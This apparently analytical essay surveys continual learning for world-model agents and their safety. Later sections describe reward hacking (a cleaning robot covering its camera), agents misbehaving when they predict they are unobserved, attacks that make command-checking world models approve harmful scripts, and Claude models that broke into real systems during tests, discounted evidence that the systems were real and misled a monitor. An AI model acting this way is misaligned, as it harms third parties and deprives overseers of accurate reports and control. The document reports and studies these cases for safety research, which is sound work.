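Suppose a robot predicts how far it will roll when its wheels turn for one second. Its model has one parameter, w, which is that distance in metres. On the kitchen tiles it rolls 1.0 m, so training sets w to 1.0. The robot then moves to a carpeted bedroom, where it rolls 0.6 m, and training on bedroom data changes w to 0.6. Its kitchen predictions are now 0.4 m too short, and the robot can't detect this error from bedroom data.

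One parameter can't describe two floors, but a model with enough parameters can forget too. A model that predicts w on tiles and w + c on carpet would be right in both rooms with w = 1.0 and c = −0.4. After training in the tiled kitchen, it has w = 1.0 and c = 0, so in the carpeted bedroom it predicts 1.0 m instead of 0.6 m. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, splits the correction equally between the two parameters because both affect the bedroom prediction equally. Training ends at w = 0.8 and c = −0.2, which is right for the bedroom but 0.2 m off for the kitchen.

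Neural networks share millions of parameters between situations, so an update for one situation can overwrite what was learned about another. Written notes are less prone to this because an agent can correct a line about the bedroom without changing the line about the kitchen.

### A model that always fits all its data

The robot would have found the right values if it had fitted both rooms' data together. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, called the Online Agent, that fits all its data so far together after every step. It uses a strategy called follow-the-leader, which *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online* (2024) defines as choosing, at each step, the parameters with the lowest total loss over all past steps.

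The agent doesn't need to store its past to do this. Suppose the robot has made 100 observations in each room. The values of w and c with the smallest total squared error solve two equations:

200w + 100c = 160

100w + 100c = 60

The numbers on the left are counts of how often each parameter was used, alone or together with the other. Those on the right are total distances, 160 m for both rooms and 60 m for the carpet. The solution is w = 1.0 and c = −0.4. A new observation only adds to these totals, so the robot can delete the observation afterwards. The order of the rooms makes no difference, which is why the model does not forget.

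The Online Agent does the same with many more parameters. Its input x is the current state and action, and its target y is the change in the state. A fixed, random transformation φ turns x into a long list of features, and the agent learns only the weights W that turn features into predictions:

W = (A + I/λ)⁻¹B, where A = Σ φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ and B = Σ φ(x)yᵀ

A and B are the running totals, I is the identity matrix, and the term I/λ keeps the weights small. Solving for all of W at every step would be slow, so the agent recalculates only the weights for the features that the current input activates, which are a small share of the total. To choose actions, it plans by rollout, using the current task's reward function to score 150 sequences of 15 actions in each of three rounds.

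The agent recalculates only some weights, so its model only approximates the best fit. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on its regret, which is its total prediction loss minus the loss of the best single W chosen in hindsight. With K active features out of D, the regret after T steps grows at most in proportion to √(K²D log T). Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles log T, which raises the limit by only 41%. Because the limit grows so much more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

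Liu and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but one is very strong. After t steps, φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ for every possible input x must lie within 1/(λt) of the average so far. That bound shrinks as t grows, and an average cannot converge to two different values, so the assumption eventually fails if the features distinguish any two situations. Liu and colleagues suggest that it holds in practice if the agent explores close to what it has already seen, but a robot entering a new room is exploring something unfamiliar. The guarantee also compares the model only with others that use the same features, all of which might predict badly. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

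### Six tasks around one table

Liu and colleagues built Continual Bench, a test in which a simulated robot arm has six tasks arranged in a circle on one table, such as opening a door, pressing a button and unplugging a peg. An earlier benchmark used the same slots in the observation for whichever object the current task involved. Because a door handle moves in an arc and a drawer handle in a straight line, the same observation and action led to different results, and no single model could predict both correctly. In Continual Bench the state always includes every object, so one set of dynamics covers all six tasks.

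The agents learned six tasks one after another. The table shows each agent's average success rate on all six, in percent, after they had learned the last one. All the agents with a world model used it to plan.

| How the agent treats old knowledge | With a world model | Model-free |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the current task only | 24.9 | 0.7 |
| Limits changes to important weights | 40.0 | 31.5 |
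| Replays a small sample of old data | 61.8 | 37.3 |
| Keeps all data and retrains on it | 73.1 | 41.5 |
| Online Agent | 72.9 | – |

The Online Agent performed as well as a deep network that kept all its past transitions, and the Online Agent's computation per update stayed constant. It did slightly better during learning, perhaps because it updated its model at every step, while the deep networks updated theirs every 250 steps. Keeping a sample of 10,000 old transitions gave most of the benefit of keeping them all, but the sample became less useful as it was spread over more tasks.

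A drawback of the method is that its features never improve. Dreamer and V-JEPA 2 learn which aspects of an image matter, whereas the Online Agent received 26 clean numbers from the simulator, including the position of every object. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can handle only a moderate number of inputs and does not represent uncertainty. It also has no built-in incentive to explore.

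The totals take up a lot of memory as well. If each of the model's 300 two-dimensional features is a 9-by-9 grid, the grids have 24,300 cells in total, and A has about 590 million entries when stored in full. Recording the whole experiment, which lasts at most 300,000 steps, would take about 9 million entries at 30 numbers per step. The totals would take less space than the recording only after about 20 million steps.

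### Rehearsing experience that the agent no longer has

A deep network can't use the same method, because its features change during training, which makes totals computed from the old features useless. It has to train on old experience again. The simplest way is to store recordings, but a robot may run out of space, and a hospital may forbid it to keep them.

*Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes DRAGO, which generates substitutes for the missing recordings of earlier tasks. One network produces pairs of states and actions that resemble those from earlier tasks. A frozen copy of the old world model predicts what would follow each pair, and the new model trains on these predictions together with real data from the current task. The generator also trains partly on its own earlier output, so one generator covers all past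 tasks.

Generated memories won't show the agent how an old room connects to a new one. DRAGO therefore trains a second policy, the "reviewer", which goes looking for familiar places. If e_old and e_new are the prediction errors of the old and the current model, the reviewer's reward simplifies to

1/(1 + e_old) − α/(1 + e_new)

With α = 1, a place where the old model's error is 0.1 and the current model's error is 2 scores 0.91 − 0.33 = 0.58. If the errors are reversed, the score is −0.58. The reviewer therefore seeks out places the agent is forgetting how to predict, and the shared world model is trained on the reviewer's experience.

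In a grid of four rooms, ordinary training left the model accurate only near the latest task, while DRAGO's model stayed accurate in most of the places it had learned. Sun and colleagues also gave simulated bodies 20 episodes to learn new tasks that combined old movements. DRAGO had the best average score on six of the eight tasks. Its largest gain was on switching from jumping to running backward, where it scored 332, against 74 for ordinary continued training and 45 for learning from scratch. On one of the walker tasks, ordinary continued training did slightly better (241 against 230). In longer training on jumping while running backward, an agent that started from scratch did best, so an old model can also hinder new learning.

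DRAGO's rehearsal trains the new model on the old model's predictions, so it preserves the old model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Sun and colleagues expect the generator's memory to become "blurry" as tasks accumulate, because each version is trained on the previous one's output. They tested sequences of at most four tasks, too few to show how fast this happens.

*Continual Visual Reinforcement Learning with a Life-Long World Model* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to camera images. The details here come from an earlier version of the work, *Predictive Experience Replay for Continual Visual Control and Forecasting* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A generator creates the first image of an old task, and frozen copies of the world model and policy continue from it, producing images, actions and rewards. The agent, which builds on Dreamer, trains on this generated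 data and on the current task.

This design must also handle dynamics that differ between tasks. A simulated walker goes along flat ground, then uphill, then downhill, and finally loses control of one foot. The world model therefore receives a task label and learns a separate distribution of latent states for each label. With replay alone, the agent came to overestimate the value of old situations. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by capping new estimates at those of the old value network and by adding random actions to the replay.

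| Average reward after four tasks | Walker | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, trained on one task after another | 450 | 451 |
| With generated replay | 812 | 1,149 |
| Same type of world model, trained on all tasks together | 846 | 2,412 |

The walker nearly matched joint training. The arm agent forgot a lot, but its average obscures this because it includes a score of 2,389 on the last task. On the first three tasks it averaged 736, compared with 2,320 for separate Dreamer agents that each learned a single task. Scores also varied enormously between runs, and the researchers restarted any run that did badly on the first task.

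### Why dynamics outlast a policy

Opening a door and closing it call for opposite actions, so training a policy on the second task can push it away from the actions it learned for the first. The dynamics are the same for both tasks, so training a world model on both creates no such conflict as long as its inputs distinguish the situations. On Continual Bench, agents that planned with a world model beat model-free ones at every memory size, including when both kept all their data.

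Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, examined which part of a DreamerV3 agent forgets. The agent learned four small grid-world tasks in sequence and kept every recording. By the end of all three runs, it could no longer pass the second task, which was to cross a room through a gap in a wall. Its final scores were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, against a pass mark of 0.6. Yet its world model still distinguished success from failure on that task as well as it had when the agent first learned the task.

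Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy, using imagined rollouts and no new experience. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning failed to recover the skill in any run. Imitating the quarter of the rollouts that the world model scored highest recovered it in all three runs, so the world model still held enough knowledge to restore the skill. When the agent rehearsed this way throughout training, it kept all four tasks in every run.

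The agent was small, its environments were simple, and the model retained what it had learned only because it kept training on old recordings. Without them, the agent's score on a first task fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27 after it learned a second.

Learned dynamics can also fail to transfer to new places where the same rules apply. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained world models in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the others, where movement worked identically. Models that received the agent's coordinates made larger errors in the new rooms, especially far outside the range of coordinates they had trained on. Models that received distances to nearby obstacles stayed much more accurate. A model can learn that the agent stops at x = 3 instead of learning that walls stop the agent, which is also true in other rooms. Mesbah and Wu chose distances because they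 suit this test. They also found that latent states did not become independent of location on their own.

One way to limit forgetting is to build the world model from reusable parts. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (Zhou, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on robot tasks that recombine elements of earlier ones. A modular world model balanced reuse against forgetting better than conventional methods, but no method fully solved the problem.

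### When remembering is the mistake

Fitting all past data works when a robot moves between rooms, but not when its motor fails. Suppose the robot has rolled 1.0 m on tiles in each of 100,000 trials when its motor loses half its power. After 10,000 more trials at 0.5 m, a follow-the-leader model of the tiled floor still predicts 0.95 m.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) bounds the prediction error of models that estimate their own uncertainty. The bound has one term for lack of data and another for how much the dynamics drifted while the agent collected the data. The model's uncertainty estimate reflects only the lack of data, so with a long enough record the estimate can be low even when the predictions are wrong. Using only recent data reduces the drift term but increases the term for lack of data. In tests on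 a simulated pendulum whose motor weakened, agents that periodically deleted all their data or kept only a recent window recovered, but an agent that used all its data did not.

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) compared three ways a DreamerV3 agent that had learned to walk could respond to a sudden change. The agent could keep training on all its recordings, discard most of the old ones, or restart the part of the model that predicts dynamics. The comparison used the agent's average scores after the change.

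| Change | Response | First 30,000 frames | Next 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubles | Keep everything | 268 | 256 |
| | Restart the dynamics model | 171 | 441 |
| | Discard old recordings | 323 | 459 |
| Motors at half strength | Keep everything | 172 | 173 |
| | Restart the dynamics model | 183 | 440 |
| | Discard old recordings | 278 | 467 |

Discarding recordings worked best early on because the agent still knew how to interpret its sensors and had to relearn only how its body moved. But when gravity rose by just half, most of the old data was still useful, so the agent that kept everything returned to about 900, while the one that discarded its recordings levelled off at about 716.

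An agent can detect a shift from a jump in its prediction errors, but the jump alone does not show how to respond. For example, a robot that has rolled onto carpet and a robot with a failing motor might both travel 0.6 m where they expected 1.0 m. The first should keep its old data, while the second should discard it. A robot that can't see the carpet cannot distinguish the two cases from a single push.

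### Should a deployed agent keep learning?

Most deployed agents avoid these choices by not learning at all. Developers train a model, freeze it and replace it when it gets bad enough. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent should instead keep learning whenever its environment is too complex to master in advance and it still receives a trustworthy reward. They list four sources of change after deployment:

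- **The agent's own actions.** When the taxi company Lyft sends a driver across town, that driver is no longer available for the next passenger nearby.
- **Changes in the environment.** Seasons turn, hardware ages and markets shift.
- **Changing goals.** An operator may revise what it wants from the agent.
- **Novelty.** The agent meets situations that its training never covered.

The best commercial examples in favor of online learning are Lyft, which credits it with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year, and Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers. Cursor collects feedback and trains a new version in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. This approach led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Both systems learn policies or values, though, so they are only indirect evidence about world models. Cursor Tab could also support the case for frozen models, since it can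 be seen as a frozen model that its developers replace very often.

Behdin and colleagues also simulated a pendulum whose hinge slowly rusts. One agent learned continuously, and another used a copy of its policy that they refreshed every 30,000 steps. On a clean hinge, the copies eventually did just as well. On the rusting hinge they fell behind, because the friction grew too much between refreshes. How far a periodically retrained model falls behind depends on how fast the environment changes and how often the model is retrained. If its success rate drops by one percentage point per day, the average loss is 3.5 points with weekly retraining and half a point with daily retraining.

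The engineering case for frozen models is strong when the environment changes slowly. Retraining on all the data together avoids catastrophic forgetting, and on Continual Bench it did as well as the best online method. Engineers can test a fixed model thoroughly, list its failures, install the same version on every robot and go back to the previous version if something breaks. A model that updates itself may no longer be the one they tested. It can also learn from bad data. For example, a robot with a slipping wheel sensor would learn false dynamics, while a frozen model would stay as good as it was.

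Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen model gets worse too, and that people must notice the decline and decide when to retrain. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy for agents that learn while in use. These measures would make continual learning safer, but they bring back much of the testing work that frozen models require.

Their argument depends on a reliable reward, which a home robot rarely gets. A world model can be checked without one, because every observation shows whether the last prediction was right. An operator could therefore keep a frozen model in control while training a second copy on the incoming data, then switch to the copy once it predicts better. The comparison would have to include recordings from the kitchen as well as the bedroom, or the operator might switch to a copy that has forgotten the kitchen.

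## Safety when the world model is wrong, manipulated or put to bad use

A world model that predicts better may still make an agent less safe. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concluded that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. The model may be wrong about the very action the agent chooses, or someone may manipulate it into a false prediction. It may also be accurate but serve an agent with a harmful goal, in which case a better model makes things worse.

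### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a robot can pick up a glass with any of ten grips, each worth 50 points. Its world model predicts each grip's value with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 points. The robot picks the grip with the highest prediction. Over many choices, that prediction averages about 65, but the chosen grip is still worth only 50. The gap grows as the robot compares more grips.

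| Equally good actions | Average prediction for the chosen one | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 50 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 50 |

Even when a world model's errors average zero across all actions, its prediction for the action a planner chooses is biased upwards, because the highest prediction is more likely to be an overestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it is the simplest form of model exploitation. The bias grows as the planner compares more actions.

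In this example the robot scores less than the model predicted but loses nothing by its choice, because every grip is equally good. It does lose when the model's predictions are much less accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose the predictions are off by about 2 points for nine familiar grips and by about 20 points for a tenth, which the robot has never tried and which is worth only 40. The robot will choose the tenth grip about 26% of the time. When it does, the model predicts about 65 points on average, so the predicted score is highest, on average, when the robot chooses the worst grip.

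### Penalties, short rollouts and constraints

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from every prediction. With a penalty of one standard deviation, the robot chooses the bad grip only about 6% of the time. But the penalty can also make the robot miss good options. If the untried grip were worth 60 points and therefore the best, the same penalty would cut the robot's chance of choosing it from 64% to 29%.

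Disagreement between several networks can serve as the uncertainty estimate. Plan2Explore rewards disagreement, while a cautious planner penalizes it. An agent can seek disagreement while it explores in safety, then avoid it once mistakes matter.

*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) describes three versions of this caution for agents that learn from recordings. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward. MOReL divides states into known and unknown, and penalizes any rollout that enters an unknown state. COMBO makes its value estimates conservative without estimating uncertainty, which is useful because uncertainty estimates can themselves be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that even estimates that are right on average may be wrong for the plans an agent selects.

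Shorter rollouts accumulate less error, but they miss dangers further ahead. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in a two-second rollout, but it needs about 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. By the time a stationary obstacle appears in the rollout, braking can no longer prevent a collision.

A planner can also predict how unsafe each plan is, separately from its reward, and reject plans that exceed a limit. SafeDreamer does this with a Dreamer-style model. The limit helps only if the designers named the right hazard and the model predicts it correctly.

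### When to act on a forecast

How accurate a model must be depends on the decision. If two actions are almost equally good, a tiny error can make the worse one look better. A large error about something irrelevant may not change any decision.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, therefore compare the predicted gain with the possible error. Their agent starts with a reference action that it would take anyway. It replaces this with an action favoured by the model only if

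predicted gain − bound on model error − bound on estimation error > 0

Estimation error arises because the agent can run only a limited number of rollouts. If the predicted gain is 12 points and the bounds are 8 and 1, the agent switches. If the bounds are 14 and 1, it keeps the reference action and marks the comparison as worth testing in the real environment.

An agent can set the bound on model error using past cases in which both the predicted and the real gain are known. In the simplest version, with 99 such cases and a tolerance of 5%, the agent sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the 95th as the bound. A new error will then exceed the bound at most 5% of the time, as long as new decisions resemble the old cases.

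This guarantee limits bad acceptances as a share of all proposals, not just the accepted ones. If the agent considers 1,000 proposals and accepts 100, a 5% tolerance allows 50 bad acceptances, half of those it accepted. Zhu and colleagues also give a stronger guarantee that covers every later decision at once, even when a planner has picked out the most attractive proposals, but it requires sampling every action in every state, which is realistic only in small environments. Certifying a gain half as large takes about four times as many samples.

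In simulated environments with 16 states and four actions, the rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 decisions. Zhu and colleagues then tried a version of the rule on language agents that call software functions. For each request, Qwen-AgentWorld proposed a change to the agent's action and predicted the consequences. The table gives the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

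| Rule for using the model | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 69.1 | 65.0 | 56.3 |
| Always follow it | 22.5 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| General pessimism | 41.6 | 94.3 | 90.9 |
| Dual-Frontier | 78.1 | 98.6 | 98.1 |

On BFCL v4, an agent that always followed the model did far worse than one that ignored it, so deciding when to trust the model mattered more than having it. The near-perfect scores on the other two benchmarks call for some caution, because an agent and a model that find the same requests difficult would gain much less from being combined. On API-Bank, the agent and the model each failed on about a third of the requests. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on about 12% of requests, and no rule for choosing between them could score above about 88%. Dual-Frontier scored 98.6%, so the two almost never failed on the same request.

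Zhu and colleagues also prove that a record of failures may not be enough to tell whether the model or the agent's way of deciding caused them. Suppose a robot takes the left corridor and arrives late. The record does not show what would have happened in the right corridor, so an operator can't tell whether the model was wrong about that corridor or the robot planned badly. In 400 pairs of environments that differed only in the result of one untried action, identifying the cause from the record alone succeeded 50.25% of the time, about chance. Testing the untried action raised this to 100%.

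### Attacks on a model that checks actions

An agent can check a command in a world model before running it on a real computer. This protects against some accidents, but it also gives an attacker a new target. If a harmful command looks harmless in the simulation, the agent may approve it.

In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such predictions go wrong. They ran 700 short scripts in a sandbox and compared the results with the predictions of two language world models. The scripts were divided into seven groups, each aimed at a different weakness. Qwen-AgentWorld's smaller model predicted the exact output of 48% of the scripts, and Meta's Code World Model predicted 23%.

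The models did better at predicting the exit code, which reports whether a script succeeded or failed. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted it correctly for 91% of scripts and Code World Model for 77%. But 612 of the 700 scripts ended normally, so a program that always predicted success would have scored 87%.

| How the script ended | Scripts | Qwen-AgentWorld, exit code correct | Code World Model, exit code correct |
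|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 612 | 97% | 88% |
| With an error | 13 | 31% | 8% |
| Out of time or memory | 75 | 49% | 1% |

Both models tended to predict success, which is the wrong bias for a safety check. In a separate test, both underestimated programs' running time in 95% of cases, often predicting less than a second for programs that ran for tens of minutes. An attacker could use such errors to tie up a computer.

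Imgrund and colleagues distinguish flaws that better training could fix from flaws that will remain. Training could help with misleading names, hidden instructions and very long outputs. Qwen-AgentWorld already predicted 96% of outputs correctly in the group with hidden instructions, which often work as an attack on ordinary language models. The other flaws will remain because no program can work out the running time of every other program, and a model cannot determine the result of a random event in advance or the state of a network it has not observed.

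These figures do not measure how often a real attack would succeed. The scripts were deliberately hard, the test required an exact match, and many wrong predictions would do no harm. Imgrund and colleagues did not attack a complete agent, and in July 2026 they knew of no public agent system that relied on such a model. But an attacker can try many times and needs only one success.

The same errors can do damage without an attacker. In one example, a script is meant to clean up a project's folder, and the model assumes a setting that build servers normally provide. The real computer lacks that setting, so the script deletes system files instead.

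Imgrund and colleagues recommend giving the world model accurate details of the computer, such as its software versions and current load. An agent can fix random values in advance and use them in both the simulation and the real run. It can also run the simulation several times and treat differing results as a warning. Limits on time, memory and output contain the damage when a prediction is wrong, although stopping a program halfway can leave the system in a bad state. Imgrund and colleagues also advise treating both the agent and the world model as untrusted components.

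### Can one false observation spoil a whole rollout?

A rollout has no new observations to correct it. If a false camera image makes a car's model register an occupied lane as empty, the whole predicted future can be coherent and still be wrong from the start.

Whether the disturbance grows depends on the model. After ten steps, a disturbance that is multiplied by 1.2 at each step is about six times as large, while one that is halved at each step is less than a thousandth of its original size.

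Parmar slightly altered the first observation given to a small recurrent network and measured the change in its latent state. At the first step, the change was 2.26 times as large as in a network without memory. This ratio fell to 1.01 at the second step and 0.02 by the fifth. The first-step ratio was 0.65 for a version with random latent states and 0.026 for a DreamerV3 model saved for debugging. Training the recurrent network on altered observations reduced its first-step ratio by 59.5%, to 0.92.

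Parmar presents this as evidence for "trajectory-persistent" attacks, but the definition requires a ratio well above 1 after the first step, and none of these tests produced one. The disturbance changed the recurrent network's predicted total reward by less than 0.2%. The result does not show that real models are safe either, because the recurrent network started from small random weights, which make disturbances fade, and the DreamerV3 model received dummy observations. A trained model has to retain information about things that are out of sight, and it could retain a false obstacle just as well as a real one.

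The evidence from driving is somewhat stronger. Parmar cites an attack that increased a world model's planning error by about 20%, though even a large change in a plan does not necessarily cause an accident. Wang and colleagues recommend stating how far an attack got, from changing a prediction to changing a plan, then an action, and finally causing harm. *False Prophets* demonstrated changed predictions, and Parmar's DreamerV3 test also found a small change in the chosen action.

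An attacker who corrupts the training data can do more lasting damage than one who alters an observation, because a false rule in a persistent world model affects every later task that uses it. Parmar describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose model predicts unrealistically good results whenever a certain supplier's logo appears. Ordinary tests would miss this, because the model would be accurate about every other supplier.

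### An accurate model in the service of a wrong goal

Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for how little dirt its camera sees. A model-free robot might eventually cover the camera by chance, and its owner would probably notice the early attempts. A robot with a good world model can discover in a rollout that a covered camera sees no dirt, and then cover the camera on the first day.

This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. It differs from model exploitation because the model correctly predicts that the camera will see no dirt. Uncertainty penalties and better training data therefore won't help, and improving the model makes the trick easier to find.

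Foresight could make deception easier in a similar way. Suppose an agent wants something its overseers would forbid, and it gains 1 point if it misbehaves unobserved but loses 9 if it gets caught. The agent gains on average from misbehaving only when the chance of being caught is below 10%. It has reason to behave well all the time if it can't tell a test from real use, but if it can predict when people are watching, it can misbehave the rest of the time.

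According to Parmar, deceiving evaluators requires a world model that covers them, a policy that can act on its predictions about them, and a goal that deception would serve. A world model of a robot arm and a table doesn't include evaluators. A language model is trained on a lot of text about how people test AI systems, so it may be able to predict evaluators' behavior without any exploration.

Most of this is argument rather than evidence. Researchers have documented many agents that exploited a badly specified reward, and some that learned the wrong goal in training and pursued it in a new setting. Parmar acknowledges that nobody has directly demonstrated such wrong goals or deception in frontier world models. The most direct test would be to give an agent with a badly specified reward a better and a worse world model and compare how often it exploited that reward, but no experiment here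 did this.

Foresight also lets an agent avoid harm. An agent that can predict that a command will delete a customer's files can refuse to run it, while one without a world model might learn this only after the files are gone. A robot can practise dangerous manoeuvres in its world model and avoid them in reality. People can also run a proposed plan through a separate world model before they approve it. According to a theorem by Richens and colleagues, a broadly competent agent must contain a world model, so developers can't remove foresight without giving up much of the agent's competence.

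I find this reply convincing for accidents but not for agents with the wrong goals. Predicting that files will disappear prevents harm only if the agent treats their loss as bad. Developers can still decide who else gets to use the model. If overseers can query it too, it helps them catch the covered camera instead of helping only the agent.

### Claude models that discounted evidence

An agent's account of its environment can be wrong without any failure of learning. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and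 15 systems installed it.

The models believed they were in a simulation because people had told them so, not because they had learned it by exploring. The models' own failure was to discount evidence that they were not. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

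The false belief that the targets were simulated does not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It had also noted several times that its next step would work whether the systems were real or simulated. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the models' own statements.

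Anthropic found that the models pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, but it found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the tasks. The incidents are therefore not examples of the deception described above. However, the models' stated reasoning can mislead an overseer. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

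### What safety assurance requires

Safety assurance means building a justified case that a system will operate acceptably safely in its intended setting. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that besides good predictions from a world model, such a case needs explicit statements of the model's assumptions and uncertainty, what causes what, which behaviour is admissible, the system's operating limits, and the conditions under which each safety claim holds.

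The world model of a self-driving car tested in clear weather may have learned that collisions are more common in fog. Assurance engineers also need to know what happens to this car when fog reduces its camera's range, which is a question about an intervention. In fog, the car must detect that it has left the tested conditions and work out what it can still do safely. Most world models do not record which conditions were tested or what is safe outside them, so engineers have to keep that information elsewhere and make sure it agrees with the model.

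Wang and colleagues sort the evidence for a safety claim into four levels:

- **Model.** Does the model predict hazards, and is its confidence justified?
- **Planning.** Does the agent still rank the plans correctly when the predictions are slightly wrong?
- **Behaviour.** Does the agent avoid collisions and broken rules when it acts?
- **Operation.** Can people detect problems, intervene and restore an earlier version over months of use?

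Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, and even good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it seems. A car that completes 1,000 independent trips without a collision could still have a true collision rate as high as 3 in 1,000 trips, at 95% confidence.

People who supervise the system may also trust it too much. Parmar notes that a detailed simulation of the future seems more authoritative than a simple warning, and that people base their trust on average performance. They may therefore trust the model most in the rare situations where it is least reliable. They have a better chance of noticing when it is unreliable if they see the range of possible outcomes and must confirm any irreversible action.

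Since no model will predict every hazard, Wang and colleagues also ask whether an agent can return from a bad state to an acceptable one in time. A delivery robot whose camera fails can usually stop where it is, but a drone cannot, so its engineers have to show that it can still land.

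## Safety of agents that keep learning after deployment

Developers usually test an AI model before release and assume the results still describe the product people use months later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. An agent that learns on the job keeps changing after deployment, so even if it passed its tests in January, the version a customer uses in June may never have been put through them.

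An agent's behavior can change after release even if its weights never do. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish learning within one session, learning stored externally in forms such as notes or skill files, and learning that changes the weights. Developers who rely on release tests assume that a system will behave the same way next month as it does today, and the same way for every user. Neither assumption holds for an agent that keeps what it learns. If a company releases such an agent to 10,000 customers, their copies will soon differ slightly from one another.

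Monitors of deployed agents have the same weakness, because developers calibrate them on the agent as released. They may flag actions the agent has since learned to do properly and miss faults it has picked up.

### How an agent's goals could drift

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of forum posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, considers how continual learning could affect a language agent's goals. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways this could happen.

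The first risk is that developers lose control over how lessons generalise. During training, they choose the examples and can remove those that teach bad habits. After release, the agent learns from whatever examples it meets in its work, and it gets better at whatever that work rewards. Similarly, people can become less honest about how they spend their time if their employer rewards billable hours.

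The second route is reflection. An agent instructed to be both helpful and harmless will meet requests where the two conflict, and it may resolve the conflict by ranking one above the other. An agent with memory can save that conclusion and apply it from then on, whereas a chatbot without memory loses it when the conversation ends. The agent might also replace several values with one simpler value that seems to cover them all, as utilitarians do when they derive everyday moral rules from welfare. People might welcome the result or find it appalling.

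The third is that when many copies of an agent share a memory bank or a weight update, a conclusion that one copy reaches can affect all the others. Values that give an agent a reason to influence later copies would be especially likely to spread this way.

Safety training also loses what Subramani and colleagues call the last-mover advantage. At present, developers can train a model to behave well and then freeze it, so no later training can undo that behavior. When an agent learns on the job, that learning comes after safety training and could undo it. The agent can also learn from documents at work what developers deliberately left out of its training data. Developers could restore the advantage by giving the agent a little character training every day before it resumes work, but nobody knows yet how well this would hold up over months of learning.

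Most of this is argument rather than observation, though some of the mechanisms exist. Copies of Claude Code working on the same task can share a file of instructions, and some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post text that recreates the persona elsewhere. Researchers have also found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more broadly, but they did the fine-tuning deliberately. Subramani and colleagues give no example of a deployed agent that revised its main objectives by reflection or passed new values to its copies through shared memory, and their fourth post, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, acknowledges that continual learning "largely doesn't exist yet in LLMs". They also expect much less danger from updates that are readable and limited in how much they can change the agent.

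### Harmless experience, harmful requests

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of accumulated experience by giving agents memories of harmless tasks and measuring how often they then carried out harmful requests. The models' weights stayed fixed. In the offline version, the memory was a fixed collection of workflows from past tasks. In the online version, the agent kept adding lessons as it worked. In both, the agent retrieved the three most relevant entries at each step.

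Web agents gathered their experience on WebArena's imitation websites, and household agents gathered theirs by doing safe chores in a simulated home. The table shows the percentage of unsafe outcomes before and after the agents received an offline memory.

| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
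| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

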